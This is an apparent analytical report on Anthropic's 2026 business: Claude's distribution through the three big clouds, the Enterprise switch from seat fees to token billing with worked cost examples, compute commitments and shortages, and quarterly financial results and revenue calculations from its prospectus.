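Anthropic has regained some of this control through Claude Platform on AWS, another way to sell to AWS customers, which was on the price list by late May. Anthropic runs the service and AWS only collects the money. New features typically arrive on the same day as on Anthropic's own API, according to Anthropic's comparison of the two AWS services. The customer still gets a single AWS bill, which counts usage in units worth one cent each. A company with $75,000 of usage at list prices is billed for 7.5 million units, or 6.75 million if it has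 negotiated a 10% discount.

The arrangement suits customers who want AWS's billing and Anthropic's latest features. Those who chose Bedrock to keep their data inside AWS's own systems have less reason to switch.

Changing sellers is fairly easy for programmers. With Opus 4.7, AWS added a version of Anthropic's API to Bedrock, and Classmethod's *Calling Opus 4.7 from LangChain via Bedrock's Anthropic-compatible endpoint (Mantle)* found that software written for Anthropic worked there with a new address and login. At first this interface didn't support Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, so a company using several Claude models still needed the older interface too. As switching gets easier, cloud companies have to rely less on technical habit and more on contracts and security approvals to keep their Claude customers.

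### Partners, landlords, shareholders and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, rent computing power to Anthropic and have invested in the company. They also sell models that compete with Claude. Amazon sells Nova, Google sells Gemini, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure.

On 20 April, four days after Opus 4.7 launched, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, and up to $20 billion more if certain milestones are met, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft had promised up to $5 billion in November 2025, and part of that money went into the February 2026 funding round. *The State of AI* mentions reports that Google holds a stake of roughly 14%, but it doesn't give their source, so the figure is only a rough guide.

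Money moves between these companies in both directions. When a customer buys Claude on Bedrock, Amazon keeps part of the payment and passes the rest to Anthropic, which spends some of it on renting Amazon's computers. Amazon also owns shares in Anthropic, which gain value if Anthropic grows. Microsoft's deal was even more circular, because when Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure computing power, at least six times the amount Microsoft promised to invest.

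The partners have little formal say in how Anthropic is run. The prospectus describes non-voting Class N shares, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". They have the same economic rights as the shares on sale to the public and generally gain a vote only when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon also describes its holding as "nonvoting preferred stock", as quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

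The three cloud companies have influence over Anthropic because it relies on them for customers and computing power. Nearly half of its revenue comes through their clouds. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its computing commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion, so the three companies account for at least about a third. A dispute with one of them could reduce Anthropic's sales and computing capacity at the same time.

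The partners would also lose from such a dispute. Rijo points out that in one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its Anthropic investment than from advertising. Most of that income is a paper gain, which could shrink if Anthropic's value fell. So although Amazon may want Nova to do well, it has good reason not to push customers away from Claude. The same is true of Google and Gemini, though Gemini competes much more closely with Claude, and a customer who chooses it pays Google alone.

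### Was being on all three clouds an advantage?

In April 2026, Claude was available on more of the big clouds than its closest rivals. When Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, it presented Azure as the only cloud with both Claude and OpenAI's best GPT models, according to EngGist's *Introducing Anthropic’s Claude models in Microsoft Foundry*, a summary of Microsoft's announcement. Amazon and Google already sold Claude, so all three big clouds offered Anthropic's best models, but only Azure offered OpenAI's. Google sold Gemini through its own cloud.

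Being on all three clouds was unusual only among the strongest models whose files are not public. Meta and Mistral publish the files of many of their models, and any cloud company can run those. Bedrock sells models from both companies, but in April those models did not come close to Opus 4.7 on difficult programming work.

Classmethod notes that OpenAI had announced a partnership with Amazon in February, two months before Opus 4.7 came out. So Anthropic couldn't count on staying the only one of the two with a strong position at AWS, where many of its business customers already had accounts.

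Selling through three clouds was less of an advantage in practice than it sounds. Amazon and Google ran Claude themselves, but Microsoft resold a service that Anthropic ran, without regional or batch processing. On Azure, OpenAI had the better product for cautious companies. That was still true in Europe in July, when InfoQ reported that Microsoft offered EU processing for OpenAI's models but not for Claude.

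Still, the clouds clearly brought in business. GitLab had Opus 4.7 working through three sellers within days, so it could send requests to whichever one suited it without changing models. The clouds' near-half share of Anthropic's sales is harder to interpret, because some of those customers would have bought directly if they had to, and Anthropic would then have kept the whole payment. The customers the clouds most likely added are those that couldn't easily have bought directly, such as government agencies limited to approved clouds and European firms that needed their data to stay in the EU.

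## How did billing for large companies change, and who paid more?

Anthropic used to charge large companies up to $200 a month for each employee's seat, with a usage allowance included. It now charges about $20 for the seat and also bills every token at API prices. Costs rose most for companies whose programmers used agents heavily, and fell for employees who asked Claude a few questions a week. The new terms date from November 2025, five months before Opus 4.7, but many customers noticed them only in spring 2026, as their old contracts ran out.

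### The old plan and the new one

The old Enterprise plan had two kinds of seat, Standard and Premium. NPI Financial advises large companies on buying software, and its *Anthropic’s New Pricing Model* (2025) puts the seats at $40 and $200 a month respectively. Premium seats came with more usage and with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans* (2025) described the allowance as "enough usage for a typical workday" but gave no number of tokens. Employees who used it up had to stop unless their company had switched on extra usage at API rates. The company could cap how much each person spent on extra usage.

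The new plan has one kind of seat, which gives access to Claude's apps, Claude Code and Cowork but includes no usage. According to Anthropic's help page *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, companies pay for their seats a year in advance and then for every token their staff use. The minimum is 20 seats, according to Anthropic's *Purchase and manage seats on Enterprise plans*, so at $20 each a month the smallest contract costs $4,800 a year before usage. Companies that sign up online can add seats during the year but can't drop any until they renew.

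Those companies also buy usage credits in advance. All their employees draw on the same balance, and when it reaches zero, Claude stops working for everyone until someone buys more. Companies that sign up through Anthropic's sales team or the AWS marketplace get a monthly bill for what they used, so one person's heavy use raises the bill instead of draining a shared balance. Both kinds of customer can set spending limits for individuals and for the whole organisation.

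### When did the terms change?

The Information, a technology news site, reported the change on 14 April 2026, two days before Anthropic released Opus 4.7. It said some customers had started to notice the change in the preceding weeks. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users Amid Complaints Its Model Is Getting Worse* at first presented the pricing as new in April. An Anthropic spokesperson then said the pricing dated from November 2025, and Gizmodo corrected the article on 17 April.

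Other evidence supports the earlier date. NPI Financial was already warning clients about the new terms on 12 December. Gizmodo checked archived copies of Anthropic's help page and found that it listed usage-based plans by January, with one seat type for chat and another for chat plus Claude Code. By February, the page said all new Enterprise customers would be billed by usage, while existing ones could keep their old plans. Anthropic also introduced the single $20 seat in February. By mid-April, the page said older plans would switch at their next renewal.

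Enterprise contracts usually run for a year, so a company that renewed its old plan in October 2025 could have kept it until October 2026. The change therefore reached customers at different times, which may be why it took five months to become news. In December, according to NPI Financial, Anthropic was quoting the old prices for some renewals and the new prices for others.

The billing change was separate from the Opus 4.7 launch and applies to every Claude model. But a company on the new plan paid for all the extra tokens that Opus 4.7's tokenizer produced.

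*Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, an article from the research firm Forrester, dates the change to May 2026, but the Enterprise plan changed half a year earlier. The article may be conflating two announcements, since it also describes separate monthly credits for automated uses of Claude.

### Conflicting accounts of the terms

News coverage in April could easily have misled customers about Anthropic's terms. *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Anthropic charged $20 a month for technical staff and $10 for business users. It also reported that every customer had to commit to a monthly amount, and that Anthropic had ended its discounts of 10% to 15% for large users. The article relied on an account from NPI Financial that was four months old by then.

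The two seat prices match the two seat types listed on Anthropic's help page in January. A single seat replaced both in February, so by April new customers paid $20 for every seat. Companies that had signed up while there were two types kept them until renewal. Organisations set up to handle American medical records under the privacy law HIPAA still have both.

It is less clear whether customers had to commit to a minimum level of spending. NPI Financial said that Anthropic estimated each customer's monthly usage and charged for that amount even if the customer used less. Anthropic's help pages describe no such requirement. They list prepaid credits or a monthly bill for actual use, so spending commitments are not mandatory under the current standard terms.

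Individual contracts may well differ. Forrester advises clients to challenge the usage forecast behind their commitment, which suggests that some of them have to make a commitment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the prospectus that Anthropic has been trying to move business customers to multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend, in exchange for cheaper tokens. But not every customer has to commit, since much of Anthropic's revenue still comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

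The same deals show that by autumn 2026, large customers who committed to spending millions of dollars a year were getting around 15% off list prices. Anthropic may have restored the discounts or never withdrawn them from its largest accounts.

Anthropic did not change billing for smaller companies on the Team plan, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand Surges, Computing Power Strained!* (2026), which summarises The Information's report. The plan is for organisations with fewer than 150 users and costs up to $100 per person a month.

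AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, warns that costs become much harder to predict when a growing company reaches 150 users, loses the exemption and has to move from flat fees to metered usage. A company that had been paying $100 a seat would pay more after the move if its employees used more than $80 of tokens each, on average.

### Who paid more?

Nobody outside Anthropic can compare the plans exactly, because the old allowance had no published size in tokens. Suppose that a Premium seat included $500 of tokens a month at API prices, and that a Standard seat, at a fifth of the price, included $100. Suppose also that the company paid API rates for anything above the allowance. Five employees would then cost these amounts per month:

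| Employee | Old seat | Tokens used | Old cost | New cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional user | Standard | $10 | $40 | $30 | −25% |
| Regular office user | Standard | $55 | $40 | $75 | +88% |
| Programmer, moderate use | Premium | $200 | $200 | $220 | +10% |
| Programmer, heavy use | Premium | $500 | $200 | $520 | +160% |
| Programmer, very heavy use | Premium | $1,200 | $900 | $1,220 | +36% |

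The table's figure for the office user is the prospectus's average for people who don't write code, as Rijo reports it, rounded up to $75 and assumed to include the seat fee. The figure for the moderate programmer is the midpoint of a rough estimate by the website VibeCodeHQ that, in a hypothetical team of 50 active Claude Code users, each would consume $150 to $250 of tokens.

The last row is closer to a measurement. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison (2026) used a tool to estimate that a month of personal Claude Code use on a $100 plan would have cost $1,199.79 at API prices.

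Fredrik Filipsson, whose company Redress Compliance helps businesses negotiate software licences, told The Information that costs could double or triple for heavy users. In these examples, that estimate fits people who used most of a Premium allowance without exceeding it. Their cost doubles at $380 of tokens and reaches 2.6 times the old cost at $500, where the allowance ends. For anyone's cost to triple, the allowance would have to be at least $580. People who went far over were already paying API prices for the excess, so their employer pays $320 more a month for each of them whether they use $600 of tokens or $6,000, and the percentage increase is smaller for those who use more.

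The result depends heavily on the allowance. If a Premium seat had covered all $1,200 of the last programmer's tokens, the cost would have risen sixfold, from $200 to $1,220. If it had covered only $180, nobody on a Premium seat would have paid more. Willison's personal plan covered enough usage to make the sixfold increase possible, but a business seat may have had tighter limits. Filipsson's range falls well between these extremes, though it is one consultant's estimate and isn't drawn from published bills.

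The lightest users cost less under the new plan, even though the $20 seat includes no usage. An employee who never opens Claude costs $20 a month instead of $40, or instead of $200 if the company had bought a Premium seat to be safe. The new plan costs more once a former Standard user consumes over $20 of tokens a month, or a former Premium user over $180. Because the Standard threshold is so low, the office user in the table has a larger percentage increase than the moderate programmer, though the increase is only $35 a month, a ninth of the heavy programmer's.

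Replacing the two seat prices with one also slightly raised the price for light users. A company used to pay $20 a month for someone with a $10 chat seat and $10 of tokens, and now pays $30 with the single seat.

How a company's bill changed depends on its mix of users. For example, a company with 80 occasional users on Standard seats, 15 moderate programmers and five heavy ones would have paid $7,200 a month on the old plan and would pay $8,300 on the new one, 15% more. The occasional users would cost $800 less, but the five heavy programmers would cost $1,600 more.

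### The case for charging by use

A flat fee with an allowance makes money when most people use less than they have paid for. Sudip Roy, co-founder of the AI company Adaption Labs, told The Information that companies set subscription prices assuming "under-utilization", and that the profit disappears if users keep reaching their limits. Working hours and holidays limit how much people use, but an agent can run all night or start the same job every 30 minutes with little attention from its owner. If each run costs 35 cents at API prices, a job on that schedule costs about $500 a month.

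Anthropic argued that the old plan served customers badly too. Some employees kept hitting their limits and had to stop work, while others left much of their allowance unused, and a company couldn't transfer the spare usage between them. With pooled billing, the spokesperson told Gizmodo, "light users don't create waste and heavy users don't hit walls". Anthropic also had its own reasons to discourage unlimited use, because it was short of computing power.

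The claim about waste is mostly fair, since an idle seat now costs only $20. The claim about usage limits is weaker. A customer with prepaid credits can run out, so one programmer's long job can stop Claude for the whole company. Limits are common enough that Anthropic gives administrators a page showing how many employees have reached theirs and how many days of use the company has lost. The limits now depend on the customer's budget instead of being set by Anthropic, which is an improvement for a company with money to spend.

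Usage-based billing also passes on price cuts. When Anthropic lowered the price of Opus by 20% in September 2026, companies on the new plan began paying less for each token without negotiating. A flat seat price would have stayed the same until Anthropic changed it.

### The case against

The main objection is that companies can't predict what they will owe. Under the old plan, a finance department could multiply seats by price and switch off extra usage. Now the bill depends on how many people adopt agents, which models they choose and how long the jobs run. Forrester argues that a small group of heavy users can account for most of the cost, so a successful rollout becomes a budget problem. It says its clients reacted badly to the higher cost for developers and to what they saw as unclear communication from Anthropic. Even Roy, who explained why flat fees fail, said metered billing favours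 the seller and is plainly worse for heavy users.

Spending limits cap the bill, but an employee who reaches the limit has to stop. Forrester advises customers to address the uncertainty in the contract by agreeing the price of any overage in advance. It also recommends measuring a commitment over a whole year, or at least letting usage vary within a quarter, so that a customer doesn't lose its discount because of one slow month.

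Customers decide how many agents to run, but Anthropic also affects how many tokens they use, because it decides how its models split text and how long they reason by default. According to Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, Anthropic had earlier lowered the product's default effort to medium because users complained that it consumed too many tokens. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic raised the default to xhigh.

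If the heavy programmer's token costs rise by 17%, the average increase Jellyfish found among Claude Code users who moved to Opus 4.7, the monthly cost goes from $520 to $605 for the same work. Choosing a lower effort setting would reduce the cost, but somebody has to know about it. Under the new plan, customers pay for such increases, though Anthropic is much better placed to predict them.

### What customers did

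Few customers seem to have left at first. Filipsson told The Information in April that none of the Anthropic customers he had contacted showed signs of leaving, because they were happy with the productivity gains. Several IT executives knew about the new terms and were waiting to see how their bills would change.

By late May, some companies were reportedly shocked by what they had spent. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the code written with Claude to more useful features for customers. Microsoft began cancelling some of its Claude Code licences, officially to get its engineers to use its own tool, but The Verge's sources said cost was also a reason.

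Willison thought the press had exaggerated these stories. Claude Code became much more useful in November 2025, so a budget Uber set before then was likely to be too small, whatever the billing method. Willison also saw the complaints as a sign that Anthropic had found the right price, one that makes customers wince but still pay. That explanation fits Uber but not Microsoft, which cancelled.

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that an AI consultant's client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. This is the most dramatic figure but also the least reliable. Axios names neither the consultant nor the client, and almost a fifth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026 would be a lot for one company to spend by mistake.

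The evidence of smaller cutbacks is better. In June, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* said some organisations had already pulled back because of usage costs. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing.

But Anthropic gained more customers than it lost. Axios also cites data from Ramp, which handles companies' spending, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April. Anthropic's revenue from metered usage in the first half of 2026 was more than three times the total for 2025. That growth rules out a general retreat, but it doesn't show how Enterprise customers reacted to the new terms. The revenue includes payments from companies that use the API in their own products, and some spending that the new plan probably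 moved from seat fees to tokens.

### OpenAI made a similar change

OpenAI changed the pricing of Codex, its rival to Claude Code, at almost the same time. According to OpenAI's price list, which Willison quotes, it switched from charging by the message to charging by the token on 2 April 2026 for individual and small-business plans and for new Enterprise customers. Existing Enterprise customers followed on 23 April. OpenAI states the prices in credits, but Willison worked out that they matched its API prices.

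A company that disliked Anthropic's new terms therefore couldn't get a flat fee for heavy use by switching to Codex. OpenAI also moved its existing customers to token prices within three weeks, while Anthropic's could wait until their contracts ended.

Individuals still got much better deals from both companies. In the month when Willison used almost $1,200 worth of Claude Code tokens on a $100 plan, he also used $980 worth of Codex on another $100 plan, according to the same tool. Willison had assumed that large companies got similar bargains and was surprised to learn that they paid list price.

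Other companies already charged for software by use. Salesforce had done so for its AI agents since late 2024, and prices for the programming tools Cursor and Replit changed in summer 2025 because of rising costs. Although Forrester was critical, it concluded that Anthropic had stayed within market norms.

### Changes since April

The basic terms have stayed the same. Anthropic's price page still listed $20 a seat plus usage in July, according to tldv's *How Much Does Claude Enterprise Actually Cost in 2026?*, and Anthropic's help pages describe the same arrangement. The later changes concern discounts and budgets.

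In September, The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic was taking a hard line with customers who used up the tokens they had committed to buy. According to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post about the report, customers lose their discount of about 15% as soon as they reach the amount in their contract. They then have to negotiate a new deal or pay list price, which is about 18% more than the discounted price. One buyer described getting calls and emails from Anthropic's sales team "the second you hit the cap".

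OpenAI was more lenient, giving customers the rest of the month and the following month to agree to new terms. The big cloud companies typically apply the discount to any extra spending until the contract ends.

OpenAI was also cutting prices by then, which won it some business. CodeRabbit, which reviews programmers' code and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, went from buying most of its AI from Anthropic to buying most of it from OpenAI in six months. CodeRabbit was responding to OpenAI's lower prices for companies building their own products, so its switch has little to do with Enterprise seats.

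The prospectus explains why Anthropic wants commitments from customers. The company has promised to buy far more computing power than its customers have promised to pay for. Kahn reports that customers' contracts at the end of June covered about $10.8 billion of future sales, or roughly four months of revenue at the average rate for the first half of the year. Longer deals with minimum payments would make future income more certain, but Anthropic would have to offer a discount. They also bring back a fixed bill for customers, but only as a minimum.

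On 28 October, Anthropic announced a budgeting tool for companies on the Enterprise plan. *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) describes shared team budgets and reports on the work employees do with Claude. Previously, a company could limit spending for one person or for everyone. With a team budget, a programmer with a long job can use what colleagues haven't spent, and the finance department still knows the most the team can spend.

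## Did Anthropic have enough computing power, and did it make money at these prices?

Anthropic did not have enough computing power in spring 2026 to give every customer reliable service, and the Google chips it ordered ten days before the launch of Opus 4.7 would not start arriving until 2027. It earned much more from customers than it spent answering their requests. After paying for research as well, it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but about nine tenths of that came from an accounting rule and cost no cash.

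### Why each token uses computing power

An extra copy of an ordinary program costs its maker almost nothing, but Claude has to do new calculations for every request. It can read many input tokens at once, but it writes its answer one token at a time and repeats its calculations for each, which is a large part of why output costs more. One chip can work on several customers' requests together, up to a limit. Beyond that, customers wait or get error messages until Anthropic finds more chips. If customers send twice as many tokens, Anthropic needs about twice as many chips, unless it can get more work out of each one.

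In a podcast interview in May, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, finance chief Krishna Rao said Anthropic divides its chips among developing models, helping its own staff and serving customers. The computing power that staff use could bring in billions of dollars of revenue if customers had it instead. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, and has spent years on software that lets it move work between them.

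Rao called buying computing power one of the company's hardest decisions, because suppliers need long notice and small differences in growth compound. After two years, demand that grows 10% a month is about ten times as large, while demand that grows 15% a month is almost 29 times as large. A company that planned for the lower rate and got the higher one would have about a third of the chips it needed. One that made the opposite mistake would be paying for almost three times as many as it needed. "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business," Rao said. A company that buys too little can't serve its customers and falls behind its rivals.

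### Outages and usage limits

Anthropic's API worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April 2026, so it was down for nearly 23 hours in total, or about 15 minutes a day on average. At 99.9%, a common target for cloud services, it would have been down for just over two hours.

Software faults also cause outages, so the uptime figure alone doesn't prove that Anthropic was short of chips. But Anthropic was limiting how much subscribers could use Claude, which a company with spare capacity has less reason to do. Some business customers switched to other suppliers because of the outages, but the company's revenue in the second quarter was still 2.4 times that of the first.

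In its announcement of 6 April, Anthropic cited "extraordinary demand" as a reason to buy more capacity. In May, Rao admitted that the company sometimes gets its demand forecasts wrong. It also reserves a minimum amount of computing power for developing models, even when that makes it harder to serve customers. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of Rao's interview, concludes that the usage limits were therefore a deliberate choice to protect research. Rao didn't link the minimum to any particular limit, but customers were short of capacity partly because Anthropic had reserved some for itself.

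### New supplies of computing power

Companies measure large data centres by the electrical power they can draw, in gigawatts. On 6 April, Anthropic said only that its agreement with Google and Broadcom covered "multiple gigawatts". DataCenterNews' *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal with Google, Broadcom* (2026) put it at roughly 3.5 gigawatts, while Rao gave a figure of five gigawatts in May. The two figures may cover different things, because Anthropic both rents capacity in Google's cloud and leases Google chips through Broadcom.

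Later in April, Anthropic agreed to take up to five gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips and to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic and resell Claude, so Anthropic was becoming more dependent on both.

Anthropic got computing power sooner from SpaceX, the rocket company, which also develops AI models that compete with Claude. By mid-May, Anthropic had arranged to use Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that was already running. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and included a second Colossus cluster. According to inter.capital, the contract could cost up to $45 billion, or 36 monthly payments, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Podcast Digest reports that the capacity was meant for individual subscribers, including the heavy users whose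 usage Anthropic had been limiting.

The price shows how badly Anthropic wanted chips it could use right away. Three months of payments come to $3.75 billion, or 79% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, revenue had grown enough that the same payments were 22% of it.

inter.capital puts the three deals together at about $145 billion. That is simply the $100 billion for Amazon plus the $45 billion for SpaceX, so it leaves out whatever the Google and Broadcom chips will cost.

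### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

Published totals rose from $518 billion to almost $900 billion within five weeks in autumn 2026, but much of the difference comes from what each total counts. The earliest, from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), covers computing power over the next decade. It appeared a month before Anthropic published its prospectus.

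The October prospectus left the overall total for Anthropic's contracts blank (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so readers added them up themselves. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counted seven large contracts. Anthropic gave the total a week later in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Date | Who gave the total | Amount | What it covers |
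|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | PYMNTS | $518 billion | Computing power over about ten years |
| 26 October | Kahn | At least $475 billion | Cloud computing only |
| 26 October | Kahn | Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and leased chips |
| 27 October | Tully | $630 billion | Seven large contracts |
| 28 October | Mowshowitz | About $800 billion | Computing commitments to all suppliers |
| 2 November | Anthropic | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases |

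The last figure is the broadest. It includes short-term deals, leases that haven't started and contracts that Anthropic signed after the end of September, with payments running to 2045. Some of the increase came from new commitments. For example, the commitment to Google's cloud rose by $6.8 billion between the two filings, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. But comparing $518 billion with $895.4 billion would greatly overstate how much Anthropic committed to in those weeks.

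EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in contracts with termination rights or unmet conditions, which leaves roughly $682 billion in firmer commitments. The full total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that don't fix a dollar amount. Some of the long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", which means Anthropic owes the money even if it leaves the computers idle.

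About half of the total, $447.5 billion, falls due before 2031. The bill for the twelve months from October 2026 is $69.8 billion, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line of $14.8 billion, which was enough to pay the first year's bill twice. To cover the years after that, it would need much higher revenue or more money from investors. By the end of September, customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future sales.

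### Revenue and computing costs

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026, it was more than two dollars. These are the figures for the first three quarters of 2026:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
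| Computing and infrastructure expense | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of that expense | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67 billion | $0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

The first quarter's expense and operating loss come from subtracting the later quarters' figures from the published totals. The other figures come from Tully's, Nolan's and the research firm Sacra's accounts of the two filings.

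A ratio of 2.08 means that 52% of revenue is left after computing expense. This differs from gross margin, which is the share left after the direct costs of serving customers. As Sacra warns, the computing expense also includes training new models, research and employees' own use of Claude, so it overstates the cost of serving customers.

Even if Anthropic had used every chip to serve customers, it would have had 52% of its revenue left after computing costs in the second quarter and 42% in the third. The actual share must have been higher, because Anthropic used some of the chips for research.

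Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15% of revenue, for a gross margin of about 85%. But Kahn also puts research computing at $9.7 billion for those six months, more than the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on all computing and infrastructure, so at least one of the article's labels must be wrong. Anthropic also books the cost of free users and the cloud companies' share of sales under marketing, which makes its gross margin look better. Before the filing, the research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that the margin on running the models rose from 38% to over 70% as sales grew, according to Galileo Research (2026).

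On average across its models, Anthropic was charging well above the cost of producing the tokens. None of these figures is for Opus 4.7 alone, so it could have been more or less profitable than the average.

Invest Like the Best (2026), another summary of Rao's interview, argues that gross margin is the wrong measure for an AI company. The same chip may serve customers in the morning and develop a model in the afternoon, so it says investors should look at the return on all computing together. That is a reasonable way to judge the whole business, but working out whether $5 and $25 cover the cost of answering a request still requires separating the cost of serving customers from the cost of developing models.

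### Operating profit and the third-quarter loss

Operating profit is what remains after a company pays for running its business, including research and staff, but before financing costs and taxes. According to Augment, Anthropic had reportedly projected in spring 2026 that it would make its first operating profit in the second quarter. It did, making $974 million, or 8.4% of revenue. Cutting all prices by 8.4% would have wiped out that profit if customers hadn't used more in response.

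In the third quarter, computing costs rose 78% while revenue rose 47%. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term computing capacity, which made up about half of the quarter's computing expense. This capacity cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If it had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have made a small profit.

The other cause was $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. These charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's adjusted figures leave out both these charges and about $1 billion of share-based pay, and show a profit of $2.5 billion, slightly more than in the second quarter. Share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders because it reduces their stake in the company, so the adjusted figures are somewhat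 flattering.

Anthropic expects to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes into service, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That should lower the cost of each token, but it also means Anthropic must buy some of the chips itself. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, and Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

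### Why was the net loss so large?

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and another $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Most of these losses came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it owes are worth more, and it has to record the increase as a loss.

Suppose an investor pays a company $10 billion for notes that convert into a fixed number of shares. As the business does better and those shares rise in value, the company owes the investor more and records the increase as a loss, though no money has left its bank account. If the shares' value doubles, the company owes shares worth $20 billion and records a loss of $10 billion.

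Changes in the value of the notes and similar instruments accounted for $94.3 billion of the $104.0 billion net loss over nine months. The operating loss was $1.3 billion of the remaining $9.7 billion, so other items outside the operating result cost Anthropic over $8 billion. But its day-to-day business brought in $6.6 billion more cash than it paid out in those nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, citing its cash flow in the first half. That cash flow is good evidence that the business wasn't using up its investors' money, but it isn't the same as profit.

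### Why did the price of Opus stay the same?

Rao said Anthropic cut the price with Opus 4.5 because customers found Opus too expensive and were giving hard problems to the cheaper Sonnet, with worse results. After the cut, according to Podcast Digest, usage rose by far more than the price had fallen. Any explanation of why Anthropic kept the same price for Opus 4.7 is an inference.

Anthropic may have left its price alone because it was confident its costs would keep falling. Rao said each new Opus from 4 to 4.7 processed tokens more efficiently than the one before, sometimes several times more so. When a company's cost per token falls, it can earn more from each sale without raising its price. The tokenizer also let Anthropic bill more tokens for the same text, so it could get more revenue from many existing customers at the same list price.

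The chip shortage probably also gave Anthropic little reason to pass on its savings in April, because a lower price would have attracted requests it couldn't serve reliably.

The other possibility is that competitors kept Anthropic from charging more. OpenAI's and Google's best models already cost about half as much per token or less, and a higher price would have widened the gap. But a May podcast about The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost* described customers as willing to pay double or triple for AI services. OpenAI also doubled its price a week after Opus 4.7 came out, yet Anthropic kept the $5 and $25 price for two more models.

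Falling costs therefore explain the April price better than competition does. Pressure from rivals was more evident by autumn. Price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, and Nolan suggests competitors' lower prices may have been the reason. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September, when OpenAI was already winning customers with cheaper models.

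## What did $30 billion of annualized revenue mean, and did it hold up?

Anthropic calculated its $30 billion figure by annualizing recent sales, and the accounts it published later support it. From April to September 2026, the company's revenue was $28.5 billion, nearly as much in six months as the April figure implied for a year. The $30 billion included the cloud companies' share of sales, which OpenAI leaves out of some of its revenue. Excluding that share would have lowered the figure by perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion, far less than the $8 billion OpenAI alleged.

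### How Anthropic calculates the figure

Anthropic gave its formula for annualized revenue in the prospectus. It multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so both parts cover about a year. A 28-day period also always has the same number of weekends, which matters for a product that people use mostly at work.

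For example, $30 billion could come from $1.85 billion of usage fees in 28 days, multiplied by 13 to make about $24 billion, plus $500 million of monthly subscriptions, multiplied by 12 to make $6 billion. Unusual usage is multiplied too, so a $50 million job that a customer ran only once, during those 28 days, would add $650 million to annualized revenue.

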